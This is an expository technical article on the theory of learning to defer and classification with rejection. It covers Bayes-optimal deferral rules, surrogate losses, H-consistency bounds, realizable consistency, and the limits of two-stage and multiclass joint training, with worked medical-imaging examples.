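# Learning to defer to multiple experts: consistency of two-stage training of predictor and rejector

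## The deferral problem and the three kinds of consistency

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either labels each input itself or hands it to an expert, who may be a person or another model. The aim is a low error rate for the system and its experts combined. The name comes from *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which presented the problem as a generalization of rejection learning, an older field in which a classifier may decline to answer but incurs a penalty for doing so. Rejection learning goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats rejection learning as deferral to a single expert with a constant penalty. Deferring to real experts is more complicated because they make mistakes, and do so more often on some inputs than on others.

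Such a system must learn a predictor, which assigns labels, and a rejector, which decides whether the predictor or an expert handles each input. Engineers can train the two together, but often the predictor already exists. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a large language model, which could take weeks or months to retrain alongside a rejector. It is then more practical to freeze the predictor and train only the rejector. Whether this leads to the best possible system depends on what "best" means, and most of the theory since 2016 depends on that definition.

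### A scan with several possible readers

A chest X-ray could go to a model, a general doctor or a specialist. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, studied a similar case using Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays with readings by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues pooled them into one composite reader. They treated that reader without AI assistance as one expert and with AI assistance as another, alongside a fixed AI model.

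On their own, the model was 92.0% accurate, the unaided radiologist 91.9% and the aided radiologist 92.3%. A rejector choosing among the three reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38.2% of cases. Accuracy improved because the three made errors on different cases. A rejector that received only the name of the finding, without the image, did as well as any other rejector.

Experts differ in more than accuracy. For glaucoma screening, *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) uses a pool of twelve human graders and a frozen AI model. It penalizes a missed glaucoma more than a false alarm, assigns each grader an operating cost, and allows for graders who are unavailable for a given case. A useful definition of the deferral problem should include costs like these.

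### The deferral loss and the best rule

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its true label, one of $K$ classes. The predictor $h$ assigns the label $h(x)$. There are $J$ experts, and the rejector $r$ takes the value $r(x)=0$ for "predict" and $r(x)=j$ for "defer to expert $j$". The deferral loss on one example is

$$L_{\mathrm{def}}(h,r,x,y)=\begin{cases}c_j(x,y) & \text{if the rejector defers to expert } j,\\[2pt] \mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y] & \text{if the predictor answers,}\end{cases}$$

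where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the predictor answers, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label; if expert $j$ answers, the loss is the cost $c_j(x,y)$.

The usual choice is the error-based cost, $c_j(x,y)=\mathbf 1[m_j\neq y]$, where $m_j$ is the expert's answer. We can add a fee $\beta_j$ for the expert's time or computing power. With the fee alone, $c_j=\beta_j$, the cost is constant, as in rejection learning. Most of the theory assumes costs between 0 and 1, and rescaling can always put them in that range. The cost $c_j$ can also include Zhan's penalty for an expert's missed glaucoma. However, Zhan also weights the model's own misses more heavily, while the formula above counts all the predictor's errors equally.

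An expert may know things that are not in $x$. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, mention a radiologist who has the patient's records when the model has only the image. They therefore treat the expert's answer as random even once $x$ and $y$ are known. The best decision at a given $x$ then depends on two sets of probabilities, which Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, write as

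$$\eta_k(x)=\Pr(Y=k\mid X=x),\qquad \alpha_j(x)=\Pr(M_j=Y\mid X=x).$$

Here $\eta_k(x)$ is the probability that the true class is $k$, and $\alpha_j(x)$ is the probability that expert $j$ is right. The $\eta_k(x)$ sum to one, but the $\alpha_j(x)$ need not, because several experts can be right, or none.

The best rule now follows in a few lines. Fix $x$ and use error-based costs. If the predictor answers with class $k$, the expected loss is $1-\eta_k(x)$, so its best label is the most probable class, with expected loss $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$. Deferring to expert $j$ has expected loss $1-\alpha_j(x)$. With no restriction on the functions $h$ and $r$, the choice at one input does not constrain the choice at any other, and taking the smallest of these $J+1$ numbers at every $x$ minimizes the average as well. This gives the Bayes rule:

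$$h^*(x)\in\arg\max_k \eta_k(x),\qquad r^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \max_k\eta_k(x)\ \ge\ \max_j\alpha_j(x),\\[2pt] \arg\max_j\alpha_j(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For general costs, the expected cost $\mathbb E[c_j(x,Y)\mid X=x]$ takes the place of $1-\alpha_j(x)$.

Suppose an X-ray is normal with probability 0.5, shows pneumonia with probability 0.3 and a nodule with probability 0.2. On images like this one the general doctor recognizes the three conditions with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, and the specialist with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Then

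$$\alpha_1=0.5\cdot0.8+0.3\cdot0.5+0.2\cdot0.25=0.60,\qquad \alpha_2=0.5\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.8=0.85.$$

The expected losses are 0.50 for the model, 0.40 for the general doctor and 0.15 for the specialist, so the scan goes to the specialist. With a fee of 0.02 for the general doctor and 0.30 for the specialist, the losses become 0.50, 0.42 and 0.45, so the scan goes to the general doctor. The next two scans have no fees.

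| Scan | Largest class probability | General doctor right | Specialist right | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Specialist |
| Second, blurred | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Predictor |
| Third, clear | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Predictor (tie) |

The model is equally unsure about both scans, but it should handle the second itself because nobody else would do better. A fixed threshold on the model's confidence therefore cannot separate the two scans.

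The formula for $h^*$ does not involve the experts, so $h^*$ is the same classifier that would be best if there were nobody to defer to. This matters a good deal for two-stage training.

### Why training needs a surrogate

The Bayes rule depends on unknown probabilities, so a system has to learn its rule from examples. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can't directly minimize the deferral loss on those examples because it needs a slope to follow, and the loss is a step function. After a small change to the parameters of $h$ or $r$, the same reader gives the same answer for almost every example. The loss therefore stays constant except at a few parameter values, where it jumps.

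Finding a good predictor and rejector can be computationally hard even in the simplest case, with two classes, one expert, and a linear predictor and rejector. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even when some linear pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with error below one half by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. The proof uses the problem of learning an intersection of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard. If the expert always answers 0, the system answers 1 only where the rejector keeps the input and the predictor's label is 1, and that region is such an intersection. Without deferral the task is easy, since linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. The paper also formulates the exact deferral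 problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle for data sets of moderate size.

For anything larger, practitioners replace the deferral loss with a surrogate loss, a function that gradient methods can minimize. In ordinary classification, a network converts its scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ with the softmax function, and training minimizes $-\log p_y$, called the logistic loss or cross-entropy, instead of the number of errors. This loss falls smoothly as the probability of the true label rises, from 0.69 at $p_y=0.5$ to 0.11 at $p_y=0.9$. A surrogate for deferral must also account for the experts' costs, and researchers have proposed many. None of them removes the hardness result. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a jointly convex surrogate that provably worked in their linear case would contradict it. Consistency theorems describe the functions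 that minimize a surrogate, or nearly do, but don't show that training finds them.

### Two formulations and two orders of training

Surrogates differ first in which functions are learned. In the predictor-rejector formulation, the predictor $h$ comes from a class of functions $\mathcal H$ and the rejector $r$ from a separate class $\mathcal R$. The rejector typically computes one score per expert and compares these scores with zero, the predictor's fixed score. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri introduced this formulation in 2016 for rejection learning. According to Mao, they argued that thresholding a predictor's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the Bayes classifier.

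The score-based formulation, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced in 2020, uses a single function that outputs $K+J$ scores, one for each of the $K$ classes and $J$ experts. If the highest score belongs to a class, the system predicts that class; if it belongs to an expert, the system defers to that expert.

Any score-based function can be rewritten as a predictor and a rejector, but the two formulations allow different systems when the functions are restricted to a simple class. With two classes, one expert and linear scores, a score-based system defers where the expert's score exceeds both class scores, which is an intersection of two half-spaces, whereas a separate linear rejector defers on a single half-space. A guarantee "within the model class" can therefore refer to different sets of systems even when all the functions are linear.

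The other difference is the order of training. In single-stage training, predictor and rejector are learned at the same time from one loss. In two-stage training the predictor comes first and stays frozen while the rejector is learned. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) calls these joint and staged learning. Either order can go with either formulation. Once the predictor is frozen, its error on each example is simply a number, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) use this to count it among the experts. With $c_0(x,y)=\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y]$, the second stage has the loss

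$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=j],$$

which is a classification problem with $J+1$ options and a separate cost for each.

### Bayes-consistency

For a loss $L$, let $\mathcal E_L(h,r)$ be its expected value over the distribution of examples, and let $\mathcal E^*_L(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)$ be the lowest expected value that pairs from $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$ can reach or approach. The difference between the two is the excess loss of the pair. A surrogate $L$ is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of measurable functions $(h_n,r_n)$,

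$$\mathcal E_L(h_n,r_n)-\mathcal E^*_L(\text{all})\to 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h_n,r_n)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\text{all})\to 0,$$

where "all" stands for all measurable functions, in effect any functions whatever. In plain terms, someone who could search every possible function and drove the surrogate to its minimum would end up with the Bayes rule, or with another rule just as good.

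This is the minimum requirement for a surrogate, and it is weak. It concerns minimization over all measurable functions, which nobody does in practice, and it gives no rate, so a surrogate loss very close to its minimum may still leave a large excess deferral loss. It also doesn't describe how a loss performs on a few hundred images. Sun and colleagues trained one rejector with a loss based on the two-stage surrogate of 2023, which has a consistency proof, and another with plain binary cross-entropy on whether each reader was correct. The first reached at most 94.4% on Collab-CXR and the second 97.5%. This does not contradict the proof, but it is a reason not to treat consistency as a prediction of accuracy.

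### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

An H-consistency bound addresses the first two weaknesses. It holds for the functions one actually trains, and it comes with a rate. For all $h\in\mathcal H$, all $r\in\mathcal R$ and every distribution,

$$\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)\ \le\ \Gamma\big(\mathcal E_L(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_L(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_L(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)\big),$$

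where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. Leave the two $\mathcal M$ terms aside for a moment. The bound then converts an excess surrogate loss, which training can reduce, into a ceiling on the excess deferral loss.

The shape of $\Gamma$ determines how small the excess surrogate loss must be to guarantee a given excess deferral loss. For one expert with error-based cost, *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves a bound with $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$ for a surrogate of logistic type. An excess surrogate loss of 0.02 then caps the excess deferral loss at 0.2, and lowering that cap to 0.02 requires an excess surrogate loss of 0.0002. For a surrogate built on the mean absolute error, which is $1-p_y$ in ordinary classification, the paper obtains the linear $\Gamma(t)=(K+1)\,t$.

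The $\mathcal M$ terms are minimizability gaps. For a single input $x$, let $\mathcal B_L(x)$ be the lowest expected loss that pairs from $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$ can reach or approach at that input. With $\mathcal M_L$ short for $\mathcal M_L(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)$, the gap is

$$\mathcal M_L=\mathcal E^*_L(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal B_L(X)\big].$$

The first term is the best expected loss of a single pair used for all inputs. The second term allows a different pair from the class at each input, so the gap is the extra expected loss from having to use one pair throughout. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the class contains all measurable functions, since one such function can match the best choice at every input.

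An example shows how large the minimizability gap can be, first for a plain classifier without experts. Suppose 60% of scans are routine and 40% are unusual, and $\mathcal H$ contains only two predictors: $h_1$, which is right on every routine scan and wrong on every unusual one, and $h_2$, which is the reverse. The better predictor, $h_1$, has an error of 0.4. But one of the two is right on each scan, so the best loss at each scan is zero, and the average of these losses is also zero. The minimizability gap for the error rate is the difference, 0.4.

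Because the gaps vanish for the class of all measurable functions, a bound that covers that class reduces to excess deferral loss $\le\Gamma(\text{excess surrogate loss})$, and Bayes-consistency follows. For smaller classes, $\Gamma(\mathcal M_L)$ remains in the bound even when training drives the excess surrogate loss to zero, so the bound may still allow a substantial deferral loss.

### Realizable consistency

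The third property concerns the favorable case in which the class contains a perfect system. A surrogate is realizable consistent if, for every distribution on which some pair $(h^*,r^*)\in\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$ has $\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h^*,r^*)=0$,

$$(\hat h,\hat r)\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H,\,r\in\mathcal R}\mathcal E_L(h,r)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\hat h,\hat r)=0.$$

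So if the class contains a perfect system, minimizing the surrogate within the class finds one. With error-based costs, a system can be perfect even if its predictor is wrong on every input deferred to a reliable expert.

Mozannar and colleagues showed that realizable consistency has practical consequences. They generated 30-dimensional data on which a linear predictor and a linear rejector can together make no errors. The expert is always right where this rejector defers and wrong 30% of the time elsewhere. As the training set grew, their integer program and their own realizable-consistent surrogate came close to zero error. The other methods they tried, including two surrogates known to be Bayes-consistent, did not.

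In ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound covers this case. If a perfect classifier exists, multiplying its scores by larger and larger numbers sends the logistic loss towards zero at every input at once. The minimizability gap is therefore zero, and the bound implies that the error goes to zero when the surrogate loss does.

This argument fails for deferral. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 surrogate for one expert is $-\log p_y$, plus $-\log p_{K+1}$ whenever the expert is right, where $p_y$ and $p_{K+1}$ are the softmax probabilities of the true label and of deferring. When the expert is right, the loss is at least $2\log 2\approx1.39$, because the two probabilities sum to at most one, and it reaches this minimum when each is one half. If a perfect system defers on such an input, scaling up its scores pushes $p_{K+1}$ toward one, and $-\log p_y$ grows without limit. A restricted class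 may be unable to make both probabilities one half at all such inputs at once, and the gap then stays positive even though a perfect pair exists. The pair that minimizes the surrogate may then make some wrong decisions because its probabilities are better balanced. The surrogate has an H-consistency bound, and so is Bayes-consistent, but it is not realizable consistent.

Realizable consistency does not imply an H-consistency bound either. The loss from *Predict Responsibly* is realizable consistent but not Bayes-consistent, and a loss that is not Bayes-consistent cannot have an H-consistency bound that covers all measurable functions. Mohri and Zhong concluded more generally that in deferral neither property implies the other, so a surrogate with both needs a separate proof for each.

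### What "two-stage training is consistent" can mean

All three definitions speak of a pair $(h,r)$. Two-stage training does not search over pairs. In the form that Charusaie and colleagues wrote down, with the true error rates in place of surrogates, it solves

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\Pr(h(X)\neq Y),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \hat r\in\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\hat h,r).$$

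A claim of consistency for such a procedure can mean that $\hat r$ is the best rejector for the frozen $\hat h$. It can also mean that $(\hat h,\hat r)$ is the best pair in $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$. The excess deferral loss of any pair splits along the same line:

$$\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)=\Big[\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r)-\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r')\Big]+\Big[\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r')-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)\Big].$$

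Training the rejector can reduce only the first bracket. The second was settled when the predictor was frozen.

In the earlier example with two predictors, we can add an expert who is right on every routine scan and wrong on every unusual one, and a rejector class $\mathcal R$ that can separate the two kinds of scan. The first stage picks $h_1$ because its error is 0.4 and that of $h_2$ is 0.6. But $h_1$ and the expert are right on the same scans, so no rejector can help with the unusual ones, and the system's error stays at 0.4. If the first stage had picked $h_2$, the system could have deferred every routine scan and made no errors. Even with the best rejector for $h_1$, the system's error is therefore 0.4 above that of the best pair, the same gap as before deferral. Charusaie and colleagues bound how large this loss can get.

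The problem arises only because $\mathcal H$ is limited. Suppose $\mathcal H$ contains the Bayes classifier $h^*$ and the first stage finds it. Then no classifier has a lower error than $h^*$ on the inputs that a rejector leaves to the predictor, whichever inputs those are. The best rejector for $h^*$ therefore gives the best pair, even if $\mathcal R$ is small, and the two meanings coincide.

The bound that Mao and colleagues proved for their two-stage surrogate in 2023 depends on the same condition. Its left-hand side is the excess loss of the pair, as in the stronger sense of consistency, but its right-hand side includes the minimizability gap of the first-stage loss over $\mathcal H$. That gap is zero if $\mathcal H$ can match the lowest first-stage loss attainable by any function, and can be large if it cannot, as in the example.

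## Joint training of a separate predictor and rejector, 2016–2023: sound for two classes, difficult for more

The simplest setting for joint training is rejection learning, where the only "expert" has a constant cost $c$ and deferring means abstaining. In 2016 researchers found surrogate losses that lead to the best predictor-rejector pair for two classes. The first such losses for three or more classes came in 2023 and are hard to train with.

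### Chow's rule and confidence thresholds

With a constant cost, the Bayes rule reduces to one comparison:

$$\text{predict if } \max_k\eta_k(x)>1-c,\qquad\text{abstain if } \max_k\eta_k(x)<1-c.$$

Under Chow's rule, if abstaining incurs a loss of $c=0.3$, the system should answer only when the most probable class has a probability above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, answering and abstaining both have an expected loss of 0.3. With two classes, abstaining is pointless if its loss is one half or more, because a coin flip is wrong only half the time.

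The easiest way to apply the rule is to train an ordinary classifier and abstain when the probability it assigns to its top class is $1-c$ or less. This requires no separate rejector, and changing $c$ moves the threshold without retraining. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, proved that this works for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, for any number of classes. The excess abstention loss is at most $\sqrt{2t}$, where $t$ is the excess cross-entropy relative to the best function of any kind. The bound is useful only if the classifier can get close to the true class probabilities, which a classifier from a restricted family may not be able to do.

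### Why the rejector became a separate function

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), gave a one-dimensional example in which the best predictor's confidence is a poor guide to when to abstain. In a numerical version of this example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 10. The label is positive or negative with equal probability below 4, always negative from 4 to 6, and always positive above 6. The available predictors are $h(x)=x-\theta$, which label $x$ positive when $h(x)>0$. Abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3.

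The best system uses $\theta=6$ and abstains below 4, for an expected loss of $0.4\cdot0.3=0.12$. A confidence threshold instead abstains in a band centred on $\theta$, where $|h(x)|\le\gamma$. With $\theta=6$, the predictor's confidence is highest near 0, where the labels are random, and a band wide enough to reach 0 also covers everything up to 10. The best system of this kind uses $\theta=3$ and $\gamma=3$, so it abstains everywhere below 6 and has an expected loss of 0.18.

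A rejector with its own parameters avoids this difficulty, since "abstain below 4" is a simple threshold on $x$. Cortes and colleagues therefore proposed learning the predictor and rejector together. A confidence threshold is the special case in which the predictor's score determines the rejector.

### A surrogate for two classes

Let the labels be $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the sign of a real-valued score $h(x)$ give the predicted label. The rejector also computes a score, $s(x)$. The system predicts, $r(x)=0$, when $s(x)>0$, and abstains, $r(x)=1$, when $s(x)\le0$. In a companion paper of the same year, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, proposed the surrogate

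$$L(h,s,x,y)=e^{a(s(x)-y\,h(x))}+c\,e^{-b\,s(x)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The first term is large when the system predicts and the label is wrong, and the second is large when the system abstains. The sum is never below the abstention loss, and it is jointly convex in the two scores.

The constants matter, because a poor choice shifts the point at which the system starts to abstain. To find the right ratio, fix an input and let $\eta$ be the probability of the label $+1$. Averaging over the label and choosing the best $h$ leaves

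$$2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\;e^{as}+c\,e^{-bs}.$$

This is a convex function of $s$, so its minimum lies at a positive $s$ exactly when its slope at $s=0$ is negative. The slope there is $2a\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}-bc$. For the system to follow Chow's rule, the slope has to change sign where the larger class probability is $1-c$, and there $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}=\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. Setting the slope to zero gives

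$$\frac ba=2\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}},$$

or about 3.06 at $c=0.3$. Cortes and colleagues proved that the minimizer of the surrogate agrees with the Bayes rule if and only if the constants have this ratio.

*Learning with Rejection* has a piecewise linear alternative with a rate attached:

$$\max\Big\{1+\tfrac12\big(s(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\; c\Big(1-\tfrac{s(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;0\Big\}.$$

The excess surrogate loss, divided by $(1-c)(1-2c)$, bounds the excess abstention loss. The bound is about 3.6 times the excess surrogate loss at $c=0.3$ and about 18 times at $c=0.45$. Cortes and colleagues also proved realizable consistency for a broad family of such surrogates, provided that multiplying a predictor in $\mathcal H$ by a positive number gives another predictor in $\mathcal H$. In their 2016 experiments, a boosting algorithm built on the exponential surrogate did better than AdaBoost, a standard boosting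 method, followed by a confidence threshold. Joint training for two classes therefore had both a consistency proof and a convex loss.

### What goes wrong with three classes

The derivation for two classes used the fact that the larger probability determines the other. With three classes, a largest probability of 0.7 leaves 0.3 to divide between the other two, and Chow's rule does not depend on how it is divided.

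Ni and colleagues turned this into a condition on surrogates that are convex and smooth in the rejector's score $s$. The condition concerns the slope at $s=0$ of the expected surrogate loss at an input, computed with the best predictor scores for that input. For the rejector to follow Chow's rule, this slope must be at most zero whenever the largest class probability is at least $1-c$, and at least zero whenever that probability is at most $1-c$. When the largest probability equals $1-c$, the slope must therefore be zero, however the remaining probability $c$ is divided among the other classes.

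The natural extension of the exponential surrogate to $K$ classes fails this test. Give each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and compare the true class with each of the others:

$$L=\sum_{k\ne y}e^{a(s+g_k-g_y)}+c\,e^{-bs}.$$

In the expected loss at $s=0$, each pair of classes $k,l$ contributes $\eta_k e^{a(g_l-g_k)}+\eta_l e^{a(g_k-g_l)}$. This is never less than $2\sqrt{\eta_k\eta_l}$, and the choice $g_k-g_l=\frac1{2a}\log(\eta_k/\eta_l)$ reaches or approaches that minimum for all pairs at once. The lowest expected value of the pairwise part is therefore

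$$M(\eta)=2\sum_{k<l}\sqrt{\eta_k\eta_l}=\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{\eta_k}\Big)^2-1.$$

The slope at $s=0$ is $aM(\eta)-bc$, so the trained system predicts when $M(\eta)<c\,b/a$. With two classes $M$ is $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, as before.

Now let $c=0.3$ and consider the distributions $(0.7,0.3,0)$ and $(0.7,0.15,0.15)$. Both have a largest probability of 0.7, so both lie exactly on Chow's boundary. But

$$M(0.7,0.3,0)=2\sqrt{0.21}\approx0.917,\qquad M(0.7,0.15,0.15)=4\sqrt{0.105}+2\cdot0.15\approx1.596.$$

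The first distribution requires $b/a=0.917/0.3\approx3.06$ and the second requires $b/a=1.596/0.3\approx5.32$, so no constants $a$ and $b$ satisfy both. The errors can be large, as the next table shows for three other distributions.

| Class probabilities | Loss if it predicts | Best decision | $M(\eta)$ | Decision at $b/a=3.06$ | Decision at $b/a=4$ | Decision at $b/a=5.32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
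| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.1 | Predict | 0.949 | Abstain | Predict | Predict |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | Predict | 1.331 | Abstain | Abstain | Predict |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | Abstain | 1.000 | Abstain | Predict | Predict |

At the low ratio the system abstains even when one class has a probability of 0.9, while at the high ratio it answers even when its best guess has only an even chance of being right. A ratio in between produces both kinds of error. More data would not help, because these decisions minimize the true expected surrogate loss. The problem gets worse with more classes because the two ratios move further apart. Ni and colleagues derived the upper ratio for $K$ classes as $(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)(1-c)/c}$, which is about 17.2 for ten classes at $c=0.3$, while the lower ratio stays at 3.06. They found the same failure when they used logistic functions instead of exponential ones.

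Their experiments in 2019 mostly followed the theory. On synthetic data with eight classes, they trained one network at each of the two extreme ratios, using a logistic version of the loss. At $c=0.4$, one network abstained on none of the test examples and the other on 28.8%, while cross-entropy with a confidence threshold abstained on 17.3%. At $c=0.05$, the three figures were 25.4%, 46.4% and 33.9%. At $c=0.2$, however, the network expected to abstain too often abstained on 23.2% of examples, less than the 28.3% for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy came closest to the Bayes loss at every value of $c$. On real data on yeast proteins, the two jointly trained methods abstained on every test example even at $c=0.4$.

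### A question left open, and often cited as closed

Ni and colleagues showed that several natural losses do not satisfy the condition, but this does not rule out a consistent joint surrogate. They wrote that, strictly speaking, whether any loss satisfies it "remains an open question".

Later papers have often reported a stronger result than the 2019 paper's. Montreuil and colleagues, for example, cite it as showing that surrogates with separate classification and rejection functions are inconsistent for more than two classes. The 2019 paper's wording is partly responsible, since its appendix sums up the exponential example with the statement that "we cannot achieve rejection calibration in multiclass setting" with this approach. Mao more accurately describes the result as a difficulty acknowledged in the paper and a question left open there.

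### The 2023 answer: which losses can work

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, answered the question by keeping the form of the 2016 surrogate and changing the classification loss inside it. Let $\ell(h,x,y)$ be any surrogate for the ordinary classification error, and let $\Psi$ be a non-decreasing function. Their joint loss is

$$L(h,s,x,y)=\ell(h,x,y)\,e^{a\,s(x)}+\Psi(c)\,e^{-b\,s(x)}.$$

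They first proved a negative theorem. It assumes that $\mathcal H$ uses the same family of scoring functions for every class, and that the scores of both $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal R$ can take any real value at each input. Linear models and ordinary neural networks satisfy these assumptions. The theorem then considers the equation

$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[\ell(h,x,Y)\mid X=x\big]=\frac ba\,\Psi\big(1-\max_k\eta_k(x)\big).$$

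If it fails at some input, the joint loss has no H-consistency bound of the kind defined earlier for any $\Gamma$ with $\Gamma(t) \to 0$ as $t \to 0$.

The theorem requires the equation to hold for every input, which is more than is needed for a fixed $c$. The slope of the expected loss at $s=0$ is $a$ times the left-hand side minus $b\,\Psi(c)$. This slope must be zero only where predicting and abstaining tie ($1-\max_k\eta_k(x)=c$), and elsewhere it needs the right sign. For example, the two-class surrogate of 2016 with $\Psi(c)=c$ satisfies the equation only at the tie, but its minimizer still follows the Bayes rule. At the tie, however, the requirement is the one from 2019, which excludes most of the usual losses.

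Cross-entropy is one of the losses it excludes. Its lowest expected value is 0.61 on $(0.7,0.3,0)$ and, by symmetry, also on $(0.7,0,0.3)$. The distribution $(0.7,0.15,0.15)$ is halfway between these two, so the expected loss of any set of scores there is the average of its expected losses on the other two. No single set of scores is best for both, so the lowest expected loss at the halfway point must be higher than 0.61, and it is 0.82. The same argument excludes every loss that treats the classes symmetrically and has no set of scores that is best for both $(0.7,0.3,0)$ and $(0.7,0,0.3)$. Losses that estimate all the class probabilities are therefore unsuitable here, even though confidence thresholds depend on them.

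Mao and colleagues found three known losses that satisfy the equation:

- The mean absolute error, $1-p_y$, has a lowest expected value of $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$, which it approaches as the probability of the best class goes to one.
- The $\rho$-margin loss depends on the margin, meaning the true class's score minus the highest other score. It is 0 when the margin is at least $\rho$, 1 when the margin is zero or negative, and falls in a straight line between them. Its lowest expected value is also $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$.
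- The constrained $\rho$-hinge loss is $\sum_{k\neq y}\max\{0,1+g_k(x)/\rho\}$, with the scores required to sum to zero. Its lowest expected value is $K(1-\max_k\eta_k(x))$, so it needs $\Psi(c)=Kc$, while the other two use $\Psi(c)=c$.

On the two troublesome distributions, the lowest expected value is 0.3 for both the mean absolute error and the $\rho$-margin loss, and 0.9 for the hinge loss. These values don't depend on how the remaining probability is divided.

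A short calculation confirms that the surrogate now leads to Chow's rule. With $a=b$ and the mean absolute error, choosing the best predictor scores leaves

$$\big(1-\max_k\eta_k(x)\big)e^{as}+c\,e^{-as},$$

which is smallest at

$$s=\frac1{2a}\log\frac{c}{1-\max_k\eta_k(x)}.$$

This is positive exactly when the expected loss of predicting is below $c$.

The positive theorem also gives an H-consistency bound for each loss, under the same assumptions about $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal R$. The last column below shows how small the excess surrogate loss must be for the bound to guarantee an excess abstention loss of at most 0.02 with ten classes, ignoring the minimizability gaps.

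| Classification loss | $\Gamma(t)$ | Excess surrogate loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin | $\max\{2\sqrt t,\,t\}$ | 0.0001 |
| Constrained $\rho$-hinge | $\max\{2\sqrt{Kt},\,t\}$ | 0.00001 |
| Mean absolute error | $\max\{2K\sqrt t,\,Kt\}$ | 0.000001 |

Bayes-consistency follows, and these were the first joint surrogates with a separate rejector to have that property for abstention with more than two classes.

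The product form also gives realizable consistency, which the additive 2020 surrogate for one expert lacks. In the product, $e^{as}$ goes to zero as the rejector's score becomes more negative, so the predictor's mistakes on deferred inputs stop contributing to the loss. Mao and colleagues proved realizable consistency for versions of all three losses, provided that rescaling a function in $\mathcal H$ or $\mathcal R$ keeps it in its class. A perfect system in this setting can abstain only where the abstention cost is zero. With this result, they answered, for abstention, the question Mozannar and colleagues had posed earlier in 2023 of whether one loss can be both Bayes-consistent and realizable consistent.

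### The price in optimization

Each of the three losses is awkward to train with. The problem with the mean absolute error is its gradient with respect to the true class's score, which is $-p_y(1-p_y)$, compared with $-(1-p_y)$ for cross-entropy. When the network assigns the true class a probability of 0.01, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.01 for the mean absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy. The examples that the network gets most badly wrong therefore have almost no influence on training with the mean absolute error.

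The $\rho$-margin loss is not convex, and it is flat wherever the margin is negative, so a misclassified example produces no gradient. The constrained hinge loss is convex in the class scores, but the requirement that they sum to zero conflicts with the usual softmax output of a neural network. All three losses include the cost $c$, so a new cost requires retraining both functions, whereas a confidence threshold can be adjusted without retraining.

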